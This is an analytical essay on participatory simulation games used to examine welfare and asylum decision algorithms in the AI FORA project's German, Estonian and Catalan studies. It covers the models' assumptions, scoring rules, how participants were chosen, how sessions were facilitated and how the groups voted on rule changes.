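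The German team kept its subject broad and built its model to explore how AI might affect the asylum procedure (Späth, Bicket and colleagues, in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume). The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) decides asylum applications in Germany, and since 2017 it has used software called DIAS to analyse applicants' dialects and help determine where they come from. Critics object that dialects cross national borders and that a person's speech changes over a lifetime.

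The team drew on interviews with refugees and on sessions with nine professionals from organisations such as welfare associations and refugee councils. The professionals worked in four small groups, each of which received one of two fictional refugee profiles and imagined that person's path from registration to a milestone such as financial independence or citizenship. At each stage they considered what could go wrong and how the person might get round it. The sessions had elements of a game, but they came before the model and supplied information for it. The team never used the finished model to design or run a game with stakeholders.

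Every simulated refugee has a country of origin, a set of documents that may be incomplete, a state of health and a federal state that handles the case. Some have a supporter, such as a lawyer or volunteer. The program classes eight federal states as highly biased and eight as less biased. Applicants pass through four stations:

- **Registration.** Everyone moves on to the hearing in the next round.
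- **Hearing.** In each round, an applicant with a well-matched interpreter has a 90 per cent chance of moving on. With a poor match the chance is 30 per cent, and without an interpreter it is 10 per cent.
- **Decision.** An official rejects the application, grants toleration (a weaker status that allows the person to stay for the time being but not to work) or grants asylum. Complete documents, a supporter and a favoured country of origin improve the applicant's chances. A high caseload in the federal state reduces them.
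- **Appeal.** Anyone without full asylum may go to court, which can hear only a certain number of cases per round. A successful appeal raises the person's status by one step, from rejection to toleration or from toleration to asylum.

Given the hearing probabilities, an applicant spends on average about 1.1 rounds at the hearing with a good interpreter, 3.3 with a poor one and 10 with none. The order seems reasonable, but the team appears to have set the gaps between the figures by judgement. Bicket acknowledges that the broad scope forced the modellers to simplify many variables or define them by judgement. They used collected information where they could, for example on how often the authorities follow a hardship commission's recommendation to improve a refugee's status.

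Späth and colleagues deliberately left DIAS out of the model because they had too little information about where in the procedure officials use it and how far it affects their decisions. BAMF had told another researcher that it kept no statistics on this. The team concludes that AI is likely to make asylum decisions more opaque and spread responsibility more thinly. They cannot test that conclusion with a simulation that leaves out AI, though their interviews and discussions may support it.

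### How the model outgrew its purpose

Bicket recalls long discussions about how to limit the German model. The partners found no part of the asylum system clearly more or less important to their research. The first version covered only the application. The team later added appeals to use their number as a sign of how legitimate applicants considered the procedure. The complete model also continues past the decision to employment and the hardship commission, but Späth and her co-authors analyse it only as far as the court.

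Each addition required more assumptions and more connections to existing parts, so changes took longer and longer. The mapping workshop was in May 2023, and development of the model ran from February to December 2024. Slow changes are a serious problem for this method because players need to see their proposals in action while they still remember why they made them. The model's size was probably not the only reason there was no game, since Bicket also mentions practical barriers such as the availability of stakeholders.

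A team could avoid much of this by deciding beforehand which rules the players may change and which results they need to see. If the subject is access to interpreters, the model needs to include the hearing, the wait and the decision, but not a labour market. However, the model won't show effects that depend on what was left out. For instance, a faster hearing might leave refugees less time to find a lawyer, but a model without lawyers would show only the time saved. The team should therefore keep a list of what it has left out and show it to the players.

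### The workload test

Späth and colleagues tested how the results depend on the office's capacity. They varied the workload threshold, the caseload above which officials count as overstretched, so a higher threshold represents a better-equipped office. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of four thresholds, keeping everything else constant.

| Workload threshold | Share of appeals that succeed |
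|---|---|
| 5 | 56.04% |
| 10 | 55.82% |
| 15 | 54.86% |
| 20 | 49.74% |

The original table describes the percentage as all appeals divided by successful ones, which would give a figure above 100 per cent, so the division must be the other way round. About two thirds of applicants appealed at thresholds below 20. Späth and her co-authors report that the number of successful appeals halved at 20, the highest setting. If so, total appeals must have fallen by about 45 per cent, much more than the success rate did.

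They explain that officials make fewer mistakes when they are not overstretched. This may well be true, and they cite earlier research linking staffing and caseloads at BAMF to the quality of decisions, but the simulated officials never make a mistake that a court could find. The program gives an applicant a 70 per cent chance of appealing if the official was overstretched and a further 30 per cent if the office was highly biased. It then uses the same two figures to decide whether the appeal succeeds.

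These rules determine the direction of the result. An appeal against an overstretched but unbiased office succeeds 70 per cent of the time, while one against a biased office with enough staff succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold reduces the number of overstretched offices, so a larger share of the remaining appeals has only a 30 per cent chance, and the overall success rate must eventually fall. The model also cannot represent a refugee who appeals against a careful, unbiased decision because she thinks it is wrong, since the rules, as described, give her no chance of appealing.

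The description also leaves unclear the probability of success when an office is both overstretched and biased, which anyone rebuilding the model would need to know. If the program adds the two probabilities, 70 and 30 per cent, success is certain. If it draws separately for each reason, the chance is 1 − (0.3 × 0.7), or 79 per cent.

The threshold at which the fall occurs is more informative than its direction. Tripling the threshold from 5 to 15 made almost no difference, but raising it to 20 made a clear one. Caseloads in the simulation were presumably above 15 most of the time, so offices remained overstretched until the threshold passed that level. A manager could therefore ask whether a modest increase in staff would leave her offices just as overloaded as before. She cannot use the model to work out how many people to hire, because the figure of 20 depends on how many simulated refugees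 arrive in each round.

### Following individual refugees

Späth and her co-authors also followed two of the 135 refugees in a 25-round run to trace how a particular person gets from registration to an appeal, which percentages don't show. They wrote a story for each, combining the simulated events with material from interviews and expert sessions. "Nadim" from Syria has incomplete papers. BAMF rejects him, he loses his appeal and his health declines. "Meral" from Iran is also rejected, but later obtains some of her documents and legal advice, and her appeal raises her status to toleration.

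Such stories make it easier for people without technical training to discuss the rules. The experts' comments also raised matters that the program doesn't contain. One expert described a woman who could not bring herself to mention a rape at her hearing and then had to explain her silence to a judge. But readers may infer more from the stories than the simulation supports. In Nadim's story, someone advises him to claim that he has lost his papers. The program recorded only that he had some of his papers, and the authors added the reason.

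The perspective of BAMF's officials is also missing, which Späth and colleagues list as an important limitation. The research participants did not validate the finished model directly, although policymakers evaluated a simplified version.

### What can be learned from assumed probabilities

A model with assumed probabilities shows what follows if the assumptions are true. It can show that the Spanish rules make moderate cases more expensive by leaving them until later, even if we don't know exactly how fast need grows in Girona. This result requires only that people get worse while they wait and that help costs more when need is greater.

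Repeating a run many times does not make its assumptions more accurate. A thousand runs with a 70 per cent chance of appeal give a steady average only for a world where that chance is 70 per cent. To find out how much the result depends on this figure, the team would have to repeat the test with other values, such as 40 and 90 per cent. The published German test varies only the workload threshold. The team most needs to measure the figures that change the result, since the exact value matters less when the result stays much the same across a wide range.

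Records could replace some of the guesses. Sabater and colleagues suggest using cluster analysis, which sorts similar cases into groups, to find different patterns in caseworkers' past decisions. Modellers could then give each simulated clerk one of these patterns. But they also found that the definitions used in administrative records change over time, so a household counted as "housing insecure" in one year may not be in the next. A modeller who mistook such a change for a real improvement in people's housing would build that error into the baseline.

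## Playing the model and proposing rule changes

Once a programmer has started a baseline model, it runs without human input. To turn it into a game, the organisers let people make some of the decisions. They choose which agents people will play, simplify the model enough for a group to play it in an afternoon, and decide how much to tell the players about the rules at the start.

AI FORA did this with social workers and other stakeholders in Catalonia in May 2023, and with students in Estonia in October 2024. Maris Männiste, Triin Vihalemm and Avo Trumm of the University of Tartu describe the Estonian game in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume. They include the game's scoring rules, so readers can work out how a proposed change would have affected a particular client.

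### From agents to roles

Pérez, Castro and López (2023), in *Serious Games and AI*, credit Clark Abt with coining the term "serious games" in the 1970s. They distinguish serious games from gamification, which adds elements of play to another activity. AI FORA's researchers use both terms for their workshops. An agency that gave its staff points for closing real cases quickly would be using gamification, and applicants would bear the consequences. In a serious game, a player can try out a harsh rule without anyone losing a benefit.

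Welfare models have applicants and assessors, and people can play either. In Catalonia, the players acted as clerks and assessed applicant profiles. In Estonia, people played both roles. Written profiles are easier to organise, because any number of clerks can assess the same profile with the same facts. A person playing an applicant can hold something back, misunderstand a question or resent the result, as real applicants do.

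A game also has to be much smaller than a simulation. The Spanish model runs for up to 100 rounds, but the Estonian game had only three. Each round of the Estonian model also ends with a stage in which clients may find a job. Their chances improve with experience, education, a driving licence, training and counselling, and get worse with dependants and time out of work. There is no such stage in the published account of the game, so players could judge whether an assessment seemed fair, but apparently not whether the resulting support helped anyone into work.

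The model can help the organisers prepare. Bicket reports that her team used its models to test how a game would play out, then adjusted the rules and the applicants' attributes before the workshop. A few trial runs would show, for instance, whether the budget is too large or too small. If it is large enough to help everyone, players have nothing to argue about, and if it runs out in the second round, they never see a changed rule take effect.

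Organisers must also decide when to reveal the assessment rules. A player who sees them at the start can discuss them straight away, but won't know what it is like to receive an unexplained result. At the Washington workshop that Luque Capellas and Wurster summarised, Erik Johnston of Arizona State University argued that policymakers are far more likely to act on something they have discovered themselves. The same may be true of players. Someone who has just played a sick job seeker will probably notice that health is missing from the scoring table.

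Pérez and his co-authors suggest that the playfulness of games can help people talk about subjects that are otherwise too sensitive. This seems plausible for welfare, where a player can describe a character's debts or depression without discussing her own. But their review is not systematic, and they offer the idea as a reason to use games in research, not as a measured result.

### The Estonian game

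The Estonian team had limited access to people in the field, so it played the game with 18 master's students from social science programmes as stand-ins for real clients and staff. Nine were women and nine were men, aged 28 to 52. They were taking an elective course on AI and social justice and already knew about common problems with automated decisions. None had used the services of an unemployment insurance fund.

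Bicket designed the game with the Tartu researchers. They modelled its algorithm loosely on OTT, the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund's assessment system. Fifteen students played job seekers, called clients in the game, and three played consultants.

Each client received one of three written profiles, named Natalja, Mattias and Andres. The profiles described a young job seeker, one with serious health problems and one with several dependants. The researchers chose these circumstances because their earlier work had suggested that the real system ignored them or had difficulty assessing them. Clients outnumbered profiles, so students who shared a profile could compare their results.

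The game lasted four hours, including discussions, and each of its three rounds followed the same pattern:

1. A client met a consultant alone and answered questions from the profile.
2. A researcher acting as note-taker calculated the score.
3. The client received a written description of what would happen next, but not the score itself.
4. Clients and consultants wrote about the round in diaries.
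5. The players discussed it in small focus groups and then all together, where everyone had to agree to any change in the algorithm.

In the first round, even the consultants did not know how the algorithm turned their notes into a result. The researchers explained it in the first focus group:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Work experience | 1 per year |
| Languages | 3 for fluent Estonian, plus 1 for each additional fluent language |
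| Driving licence | 3 |
| Highest completed education | Master's or higher 5, bachelor's 3, school only 1 |

A total above 20 was green, between 10 and 20 yellow, and below 10 red. A driving licence counted as much as a bachelor's degree or three years of work.

Männiste and colleagues say that the result determined how much support a client received, but they do not specify the amount for each colour. In the accompanying model, support means counselling sessions, training or both. Points stand for things that help people find work, so presumably green meant good prospects and little support, and red meant the most support.

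For the second round, players could choose up to two changes from a list that the organisers had prepared. For the third they could adopt all four, and they did:

| Change | New scoring |
|---|---|
| Group work experience into bands | Under 1 year 0, 1 to 3 years 1, 3 to 10 years 3, over 10 years 5; the colour thresholds fall from 20 and 10 to 10 and 5 |
| Add caring responsibilities | −3 for each child or adult in the client's care |
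| Add health | 0 to −10, as judged by the consultant |
| Add time since last job | −0.5 per month |

### One client under three rulesets

Männiste and colleagues do not report which changes the players chose for the second round. Suppose they chose caring and health, which feature heavily in the findings. An imaginary client has worked for 12 years, speaks fluent Estonian and one other language, and has a driving licence and a bachelor's degree. She has two dependants and has been out of work for eight months. The consultant rates her health −4.

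| | Initial algorithm | With caring and health | With all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Languages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Driving licence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Education | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dependants | not counted | −6 | −6 |
| Health | not counted | −4 | −4 |
| Time since last job | not counted | not counted | −4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **1** |
| **Colour** | **Green** | **Yellow** | **Red** |

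The client has moved from the best category to the worst, although nothing about her has changed. If red brings the most support, this is good for her. As with the Austrian weights, a deduction that looks like a penalty may bring help. Organisers need to explain this, because a player who sees the three points deducted for a child as a penalty may vote against a rule that was meant to help parents.

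In the second version, the client's colour depends heavily on how the consultant judges her health. She has 16 points before the consultant scores it. A score of −5 leaves her with 11 points, which is yellow, while −7 leaves her with 9 and −9 with 7, both of which are red. A score of −6 leaves her with exactly 10, and the published thresholds don't assign a colour to that total.

This problem gets worse when the players also adopt the bands for work experience. The new thresholds are only five points apart, but the health scale still covers ten, so the consultant's opinion of a client's health can decide which of the three categories he falls into. A client with 13 points before health is counted is green if the consultant sees no problem, yellow at −5 and red at −10.

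The bands themselves change who gets help. For example, a man who left school without further qualifications, speaks only Estonian, has no driving licence and has worked in the same factory for 25 years would get 29 points under the initial algorithm. That puts him well into green, although he may find it very hard to get another job. The researchers' own example is a client with a master's degree, fluent Estonian, 18 months of experience and no licence, who has 9.5 points and is red. If the players adopt only the bands, both have 9 points and are yellow. The factory worker would probably receive more support than before and the graduate less.

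One student made a similar objection to rewarding long service. The student said that the job market was changing fast, and that treating many years in one position as a sign that someone would soon find work did not fit policies that encourage people to learn new things. The bands reduced this reward but did not remove it.

### What the students noticed

Männiste and colleagues report that players thought less about distributing resources fairly as the algorithm took account of more circumstances. Students playing clients became more involved with their characters and argued for the characters' particular needs. The researchers conclude that adding variables can make an assessment more precise but also encourage a more individualistic view of welfare.

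This change may have had other causes. By the third round the students had been playing for hours, and they might have identified more with their characters even if the algorithm had stayed the same. A comparison group that played three rounds with the same algorithm would have helped to separate the effect of playing longer from the effect of changing the algorithm.

The scoring rules may also have contributed. They have fixed thresholds and no budget, so one client's support takes nothing away from another's. If every client became red, all of them would presumably receive the highest level of support. In the Spanish game, clerks had limited resources to share out. In such a game, a player who wants more help for Natalja has to consider who will get less. The Estonian game would be worth repeating with, say, five training places for fifteen clients, to see whether the players still lost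 interest in fair distribution.

Adding health also meant that students with the same profile could receive different results. Männiste and colleagues say that consultants differed over family circumstances too. The deduction for each dependant was fixed, so consultants presumably counted different people as dependants or heard different things from clients. Players pointed out that a score depended on how much a client would disclose about health, caring or motivation. Two students could read the same profile and mention different parts of it.

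The researchers tracked no quantitative results and relied on the diaries, the discussions and their own observations. The note-takers must have had a score for every assessment, and a table of these scores would have shown how often identical profiles received different colours and by how many points their scores differed. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the health scale caused occasional disagreements or made the results close to arbitrary.

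By the third round, the players doubted that adding more variables would help. They proposed a decision tree instead, in which the answer to one question determines the next. For example, a client who mentions back pain might then have to say whether the work she is looking for involves lifting. A fixed deduction for back pain treats a translator and a warehouse worker alike, even though the pain might not affect the translator's work and the warehouse worker might need retraining.

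The students also wanted the assessment to depend more on the job. They said formal education matters little in some occupations and suggested matching people to vacancies by their skills. They doubted that a single agency had the expertise to assess people's health or caring responsibilities, and thought other institutions should contribute. Some also worried that clients who understood a fully transparent algorithm could trick it.

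Nearly all of this would give consultants more to do. The players wanted consultants to add factors during the interview and have the score update immediately. One asked whether a consultant "just takes into account what the machine says" or asks further questions. But letting consultants add factors could lead two of them to treat identical clients differently, which the players had just seen happen with health. A branching questionnaire could reduce this inconsistency while still adapting to the client, because it asks people with the same circumstances the same questions. Consultants could still interpret a question differently.

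The fund could not have adopted the players' rules unchanged. Männiste and colleagues explain that OTT does not consider health because of data protection regulations. The game designers could include it because their clients were imaginary. Including health is reasonable if the aim is to explore what people think is fair, but less so if an agency means to use the rules.

Bicket's team completed the final version of the Estonian model in November 2024, a month after the game, so the players had no finished simulation to show how their changes would affect a large group of clients. The game included only three sets of circumstances, which the organisers had picked for their particular difficulties. A ruleset that treated Natalja, Mattias and Andres well might still do badly for a healthy 50-year-old without children whose trade has disappeared.

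### The Catalan workshop

The players in Catalonia included social workers who assess people with complex needs. In their chapter, Sabater and colleagues describe how the players had to distribute limited resources among applicants, many of whom had several problems at once. The organisers gave the players the SSM-Cat in the same six-category form that the model uses. AI FORA's workshops used scenarios based on real applicants' stories, so players had to turn an account of someone's life into scores.

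In the early rounds, players reached substantially different decisions about identical profiles, although the matrix is supposed to make assessments more consistent. Sabater and colleagues attribute the differences to how individual social workers interpreted the matrix's criteria. The players were well aware of the risk of discrimination and wanted to avoid it, but their scores still differed.

Small differences in how social workers score an applicant can decide who receives money. In the example from the Spanish model, the budget was 50, and applicants A and B had totals of 26 and 22. Suppose one social worker gives a fifth applicant, E, a total of 19, while another scores E one point higher on each of accommodation, employment, mental health and physical health, for a total of 23. With 19 points, E receives nothing because A and B use up 48 of the budget. With 23, E overtakes B, and A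 and E together use up 49, so B receives nothing.

The stakeholders agreed that agencies needed a common way of interpreting the matrix. They thought training with case profiles and stories like those in the game could help. Sabater and colleagues add that discussing cases together may make assessments more consistent, but they give no figures for how much the assessments differed at the start or how much the differences narrowed.

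Training makes sense when people misunderstand a scale. If one social worker thinks a 4 for accommodation means an overcrowded flat and another thinks it means imminent eviction, they can agree on a definition. But they may also disagree because one considers overcrowding more harmful to a family than the other does. Training would then make assessments more predictable by teaching everyone to apply one opinion, and the agency should recognise that it had chosen between values and not just corrected a mistake.

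The discussions also revealed criteria that social workers used outside the SSM-Cat, though Sabater and colleagues do not name them. The stakeholders debated whether to add these criteria to the matrix or change practice to follow it. Adding them would make existing judgements visible and open to challenge, but leaving them out might be right if, for example, staff were favouring applicants who seemed grateful.

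Social workers already use the unofficial criteria, so these belong in Ruleset 1. If the modellers put them only into Ruleset 2, existing practice will appear in the simulation as an improvement achieved by the workshop. The team could avoid this by running three versions: the official matrix, current practice and the players' proposal.

The game's simplifications can cause a similar confusion. When a social worker says that something important is missing, the organisers have to find out whether the SSM-Cat lacks it or they left it out of the game.

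### Choosing from a menu

The Estonian students could accept or reject each of four changes, so there were 16 possible rulesets, including the original. In the second round they could accept at most two changes, which left 11. This limit made the group set priorities, and it made the cause of a different result easier to identify than if four things had changed at once.

But the organisers had already made many of the important decisions. Players could vote to include dependants but could not propose two points for each instead of three, or different points for a child and a disabled parent. The menu had no option to reduce the points for education, although students argued that formal qualifications were irrelevant to some jobs. Three of the four changes on the menu could only lower a client's score. It also had no options for changing the decision tree, the matching of skills to vacancies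 or the consultant's freedom to add factors.

The organisers gave some students a character with health problems and others a character with dependants, then put changes that took health and dependants into account on the menu. It isn't surprising that the students chose these changes, so their choice is weak evidence that people in Estonia want them most. The ideas the students came up with themselves are more informative.

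Männiste and colleagues do not explain why they used a menu, but the reasons seem practical. With 15 clients and three consultants, each consultant had about five interviews per round. The researchers had to calculate the scores, lead the discussions and have a working algorithm ready for the next round, all within four hours. If a student had proposed counting motivation, someone would have had to invent a scale, decide how many points it was worth and give Natalja, Mattias and Andres each a level of motivation.

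A new rule can also disrupt how existing rules work. Under the bands for work experience, a client with more than ten years of work, fluent Estonian, a driving licence and a master's degree has 16 points. With the old threshold of 20, that client would need to speak five more languages fluently to be green. The organisers had foreseen this and included lower thresholds in the same menu item. A group inventing rules on the spot might well have missed the problem until it saw the results.

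The menu could be less restrictive and still be workable. Players could choose the size of a deduction within a range, and the note-takers could enter it in a spreadsheet that recalculated every score. The menu could also include ways to remove or reduce existing criteria. For proposals that need more work, the organisers could revise the model and hold a second session, as the researchers did in Mae Salaep.

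In Catalonia, the players adapted the rules during the workshop, and the team worked out Ruleset 2 from the records of play. This method can accommodate ideas nobody anticipated, but it gives the researchers more discretion. If a social worker repeatedly puts families with children first, she may want extra points for each child, or she may want every family with children to come before every single adult. Both rules could fit her choices in the game, so the researchers would need to ask her which she meant.

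## Who takes part and how the group settles on a rule

The players' backgrounds can shape the ruleset that a game produces. Ahrweiler describes a game about unemployment benefits that AI FORA held with twelve students who had grown up in China. AI FORA ran it with them in Ireland because pandemic lockdowns had restricted research in Shanghai. Each student played a character with a particular age, gender, education, home area and household. The characters could look for work, train or try to change a hidden algorithm that limited their prospects.

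The players objected to disadvantages based on gender, ethnicity or home area, and acted together to remove them. They were more willing to accept education as a criterion for receiving benefits. Ahrweiler suggests that this may be because they were all university students who had invested heavily in their own education. Twelve people who had left school at 16 might have removed that criterion first.

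### Choosing the players

In most participatory AI projects, the project leaders choose the participants. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods, and interviewed twelve of those authors. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often based on assumptions about people's backgrounds. Only six projects built a relationship with a community and used that relationship to help decide who should take part. One researcher admitted that the team had started with people it could easily contact and had left out those it most wanted to benefit.

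A random draw would take this choice away from project leaders, but a small group drawn at random can easily miss a minority. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants for a service are homeless and the organisers draw twelve players from them at random. The chance that none of the twelve is homeless is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54 per cent. Organisers who want to hear from homeless people therefore have to reserve places for them. If they reserve two, homeless people make up a sixth of the players but only 5 per cent of applicants. This is reasonable while the players are pooling what they know, since two people can point out a problem that the other ten have never met, but it is harder to justify once the players start voting.

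A list of applicants also leaves out people who never applied. Ahrweiler argues that people the welfare system has failed can provide valuable information about its flaws. She recommends that researchers start with a list of those involved and ask them to name others. This can reach people the researchers didn't know of, but probably not someone who has no contact with agencies, charities or other claimants. Officials can be missing too, as they were from the German asylum study.

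### What substitutes cannot supply

Substitutes are easier to recruit. The students who played the Estonian game had never used an unemployment insurance fund, so they knew only what the researchers had written about their characters. They could notice that a rule treated two similar clients differently, but unless a client's profile mentioned it, they could not explain that she would have missed her appointment because the bus no longer ran. If the researchers have misunderstood what makes life hard for unemployed people, substitutes will probably repeat the mistake.

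Substitutes, such as students, also have nothing to lose by accepting a harsh rule that claimants might have to live under. A claimant might hold back in front of an official who could later handle her case, as she might in a real interview.

Bicket, in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume, concludes that the results were more relevant in Spain, where the researchers had built stronger relationships with the people concerned. Männiste and colleagues recommend that future games involve real service users and frontline workers. Students would still be useful for a trial run, so that claimants don't spend an afternoon on a game that doesn't work.

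Some projects use computer models as substitutes for participants. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that selected participants had trained models to decide on their behalf, because volunteers could not vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go. Such a model at least starts from a real person's judgements, but it may keep applying them after that person has changed their mind, so the person needs to see its decisions from time to time.

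### Safe Spaces in monasteries

AI FORA wanted vulnerable people to take part and expected ordinary meeting places to put them off. Ahrweiler argues that a university may intimidate people with little education and a business setting may frustrate people on low incomes. A welfare office would be the worst choice, because staff there may have turned participants away. The project therefore held workshops in Benedictine monasteries, which it called Safe Spaces. The idea of a safe space goes back to the feminist and LGBT movements of the 1960s, whose members needed places to meet without fear of violence.

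The monasteries had guest rooms and seminar rooms, and some had staff with training in working with mixed groups. They also knew many of the people whom the researchers hoped to reach. AI FORA held nine workshops at four of them:

| Monastery | Workshops | Participants whom AI FORA considered vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Montserrat, Spain | 2 | Migrant workers |
| Nütschau, Germany | 3 | Migrants and refugees, including some whom churches were sheltering |
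| Shantivanam, India | 2 | Women of low caste or without caste, and people from very poor rural areas |
| Kylemore, Ireland | 2 | Ukrainian refugees at one workshop, Chinese students at the other |

Calling the Chinese students vulnerable because they were studying abroad stretches the term. The 2022 Ukrainian workshop was closer to the project's aim. Refugees explained how they used Diia, a government app for public services, and suggested improvements. Ukrainian policymakers and the app's developers took part online, so the refugees could speak directly to people who could change the app.

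Most participants who answered a questionnaire liked the monasteries, and nearly all considered them safe. None found them too religious, although the organisers had worried about this. Because of language difficulties, the organisers did not use the questionnaire at every workshop, and Ahrweiler says the answers are not representative. The missing answers may be from the workshops where participants had the most trouble making themselves understood.

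Some participants may also have depended on their hosts. Nütschau gave refugees church asylum, the Indian monastery provided food, and Kylemore employed and supported refugees. These ties helped with recruitment and trust, but a refugee might find it hard to refuse an invitation from the monastery that shelters him, or to criticise it afterwards. Some heads of the monasteries feared that non-Catholics would feel excluded or that difficult subjects would put their communities at risk.

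The views of these vulnerable participants are hard to trace into any ruleset. In the German research, refugees said they felt officials had judged them on their religion, family size and personal charisma, among other things. Supporters confirmed most of these impressions, but nobody checked them with the officials. The German team never produced a Ruleset 2, and Estonia had no Safe Space workshop.

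Catalonia had both Safe Space workshops and a Ruleset 2, but Sabater and colleagues describe the game there as a way to study how social workers decide. They do not attribute any rule change to a migrant worker or another service user. It would have helped to keep a simple record of who proposed each change, who objected and whether the programmers put it into the model.

### Should the facilitator be neutral?

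A claimant who takes part may still have little influence. If she joins a session with the head of a welfare department, the facilitator has to decide whether to treat them alike, and companion modellers disagree about this. Cécile Barnaud and Annemarie van Paassen set out the dispute in *Equity, Power Games, and Legitimacy* (2013), which draws on a conflict between villagers and a national park in northern Thailand.

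A neutral facilitator gives all participants the same information and the same chance to speak, then lets them decide the outcome. Nobody elected the facilitator, so she has no obvious right to steer the result. Officials are also more likely to attend, and to accept what the group decides, if they don't suspect her of campaigning against them. Critics reply that equal treatment lets the stronger party win. The department head, for example, knows the law and the budget, is used to meetings, and can decide afterwards whether to act on the result.

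Other facilitators strengthen the weaker parties. They might meet claimants separately beforehand, help them work out what they want and ask them to speak first. This can keep the workshop from repeating the inequalities outside it. But the facilitator has to judge who is weak and what would help them, and she may be wrong. For example, a junior social worker may need more help than an experienced campaigner for claimants' rights. The stronger party may also walk out, and in a welfare game that party usually has the power to change the real rules.

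Barnaud and van Paassen favour a facilitator who takes account of differences in power but states her assumptions and aims openly, so that participants can judge whether they are legitimate. This openness addresses the worry about hidden influence, but it is less helpful to a participant who rejects the facilitator's aims and whose only option is to leave.

In welfare games there is a strong case for helping claimants prepare, because staff usually know the scoring beforehand and claimants don't. An hour's practice with the scoring table doesn't push claimants towards any particular rule. A facilitator who rewrites their proposals, or chooses which ones reach the programmers, has much more influence over the result and should tell the group what she has done.

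### Voting, consensus and the order of questions

Bicket writes in her summary of AI FORA's method that stakeholders proposed changes and voted on them, whereas Männiste and colleagues write that everyone had to agree in the Estonian game. Both could be true if the students voted until nobody objected. The difference matters because a majority can pass a rule over a minority's objections, while a requirement for unanimity lets one participant block a change that everyone else wants.

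In a game with eight social workers and two claimants, majority voting lets the social workers pass any change they agree on. If everyone must agree, the claimants can block a new rule that would harm them, but a single social worker can also block one that would help them. The existing rules stay in force until the group agrees on something else, so unanimity favours whoever is content with them. It may also put pressure on the last person who disagrees, particularly late in a long session.

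The Chinese students voted by secret ballot, which reduces such pressure. A change needed a majority and donations from the players: 50 credits for a change that lasted one round, or 100 for a permanent one. The donations showed how much players wanted a change, since a vote alone cost them nothing. But a character whom the algorithm had kept poor would have less to give, so the players with the most reason to change the algorithm might have depended on donations from those who had done well under it.

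Even a simple majority vote can give different answers depending on what the organisers ask. Suppose an agency is considering this rule: if housing need and health need both count, applicants who have both go to the front of the queue. Ana thinks both should count. Ben thinks only housing need should count, because health is a matter for the health service. Carla thinks only health need should count and would leave housing to the housing office.

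| Player | Should housing need count? | Should health need count? | Should applicants with both have priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Applicants with both needs get priority if the group votes on the two criteria and then applies the rule, but not if it votes on the priority itself. Each player's answers are consistent, but the majority's contradict one another, which philosophers call a discursive dilemma. If everyone had to agree, Carla would block the housing criterion and Ben would block the health criterion, so both would be rejected and the contradiction would not arise.

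The choice of players also affects whether the majority's answers are consistent. If the organisers had invited another person with Ben's views instead of Carla, the group would have accepted housing and rejected both health and the priority. Those answers would have been consistent, but only because nobody was there to argue for health without housing.

A points system can hide the conflict. Suppose the group votes separately to give five points for housing need and five for health need. An applicant with both needs gets ten points and ranks above everyone with only one. The group never voted on this ranking, and two of the three players would have voted against it.

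Running the rule in a simulation would show them the result. For example, six people might apply for three places. Two have both needs, two have only housing need and two have only health need. Under the priority rule, the two with both needs get places, and the other four draw lots for the last one. Someone with only housing need has a one in four chance. If housing alone counted, as Ben wants, four applicants would draw lots for three places, and the same person's chance would be three in four. Carla would find the same difference for someone with only health need. Both might then object to a result that their own votes on the criteria helped to produce.

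The group cannot use the simulation to decide which vote to follow. Voting on criteria produces reasons that an official can explain to an applicant and apply to cases nobody has simulated. Voting on results follows what most players want to happen, but may leave the group with decisions that no consistent set of criteria can explain. Ben might change his mind when he sees how badly off the two applicants with both needs are. That would create a majority for priority, but only because Ben had made a new value judgement.

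The organisers should settle the voting procedure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, whoever runs the session can choose the question that gives the answer they prefer.

### Can the players refuse the system?

An agency can decide to introduce a system, invite claimants to a workshop on its weights, and then present the workshop as proof of public support. Ahrweiler repeats earlier critics' warning against "participation washing", in which people take part but decisions stay the same. She says participants need to see that their contribution makes a difference.

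Delgado and colleagues found that participants seldom have much power. All 80 projects in their sample let stakeholders help shape the user interface, for example by designing how the system explains its results. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI. The projects came from research papers, so these figures do not describe public agencies in general. Still, the researchers who ran the projects claimed to use participatory methods, and agencies that make no such claim probably don't give people more power.

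AI FORA's games let players change criteria and thresholds, which gave them more influence than participants had in most of these projects. The Estonian students chose from a prepared list, which is closer to what critics of participatory design call "pseudo-participation". But even players who can rewrite every rule may not be able to say that the agency should not use the system.

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a system the city developed to select welfare applications for further investigation. The city tested the system for bias, tried to correct what it found, and consulted an advisory council that included benefit recipients. The council objected to the project itself, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications.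 It dropped the system after new biases appeared.

In a game about Smart Check's rules, the organisers could have asked the council which facts should lead to an investigation and how many unnecessary investigations would be acceptable. A member who thought that no computer should select welfare applicants for investigation would have had no good option. The organisers might have counted her as a supporter if she had voted for the mildest rule, but the others might have chosen a harsher one if she had stayed away.

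Several researchers told Delgado and colleagues that limited participation is better than none. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. The argument for limited participation is reasonable if the system will go ahead anyway, because a claimant who gets a bad threshold changed has helped other people, even if she opposes the system. The argument is much weaker if the workshop helps the system go ahead, for instance because politicians would have rejected it without a claim of public support.

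Organisers could let players reject the system by asking them separately which ruleset would be best if the agency introduced it and whether the agency should introduce it at all. They could also run the model with staff deciding without a score, so that players can compare the system with an alternative. The agency would need to say before the first session what it will do if players decide against the system.

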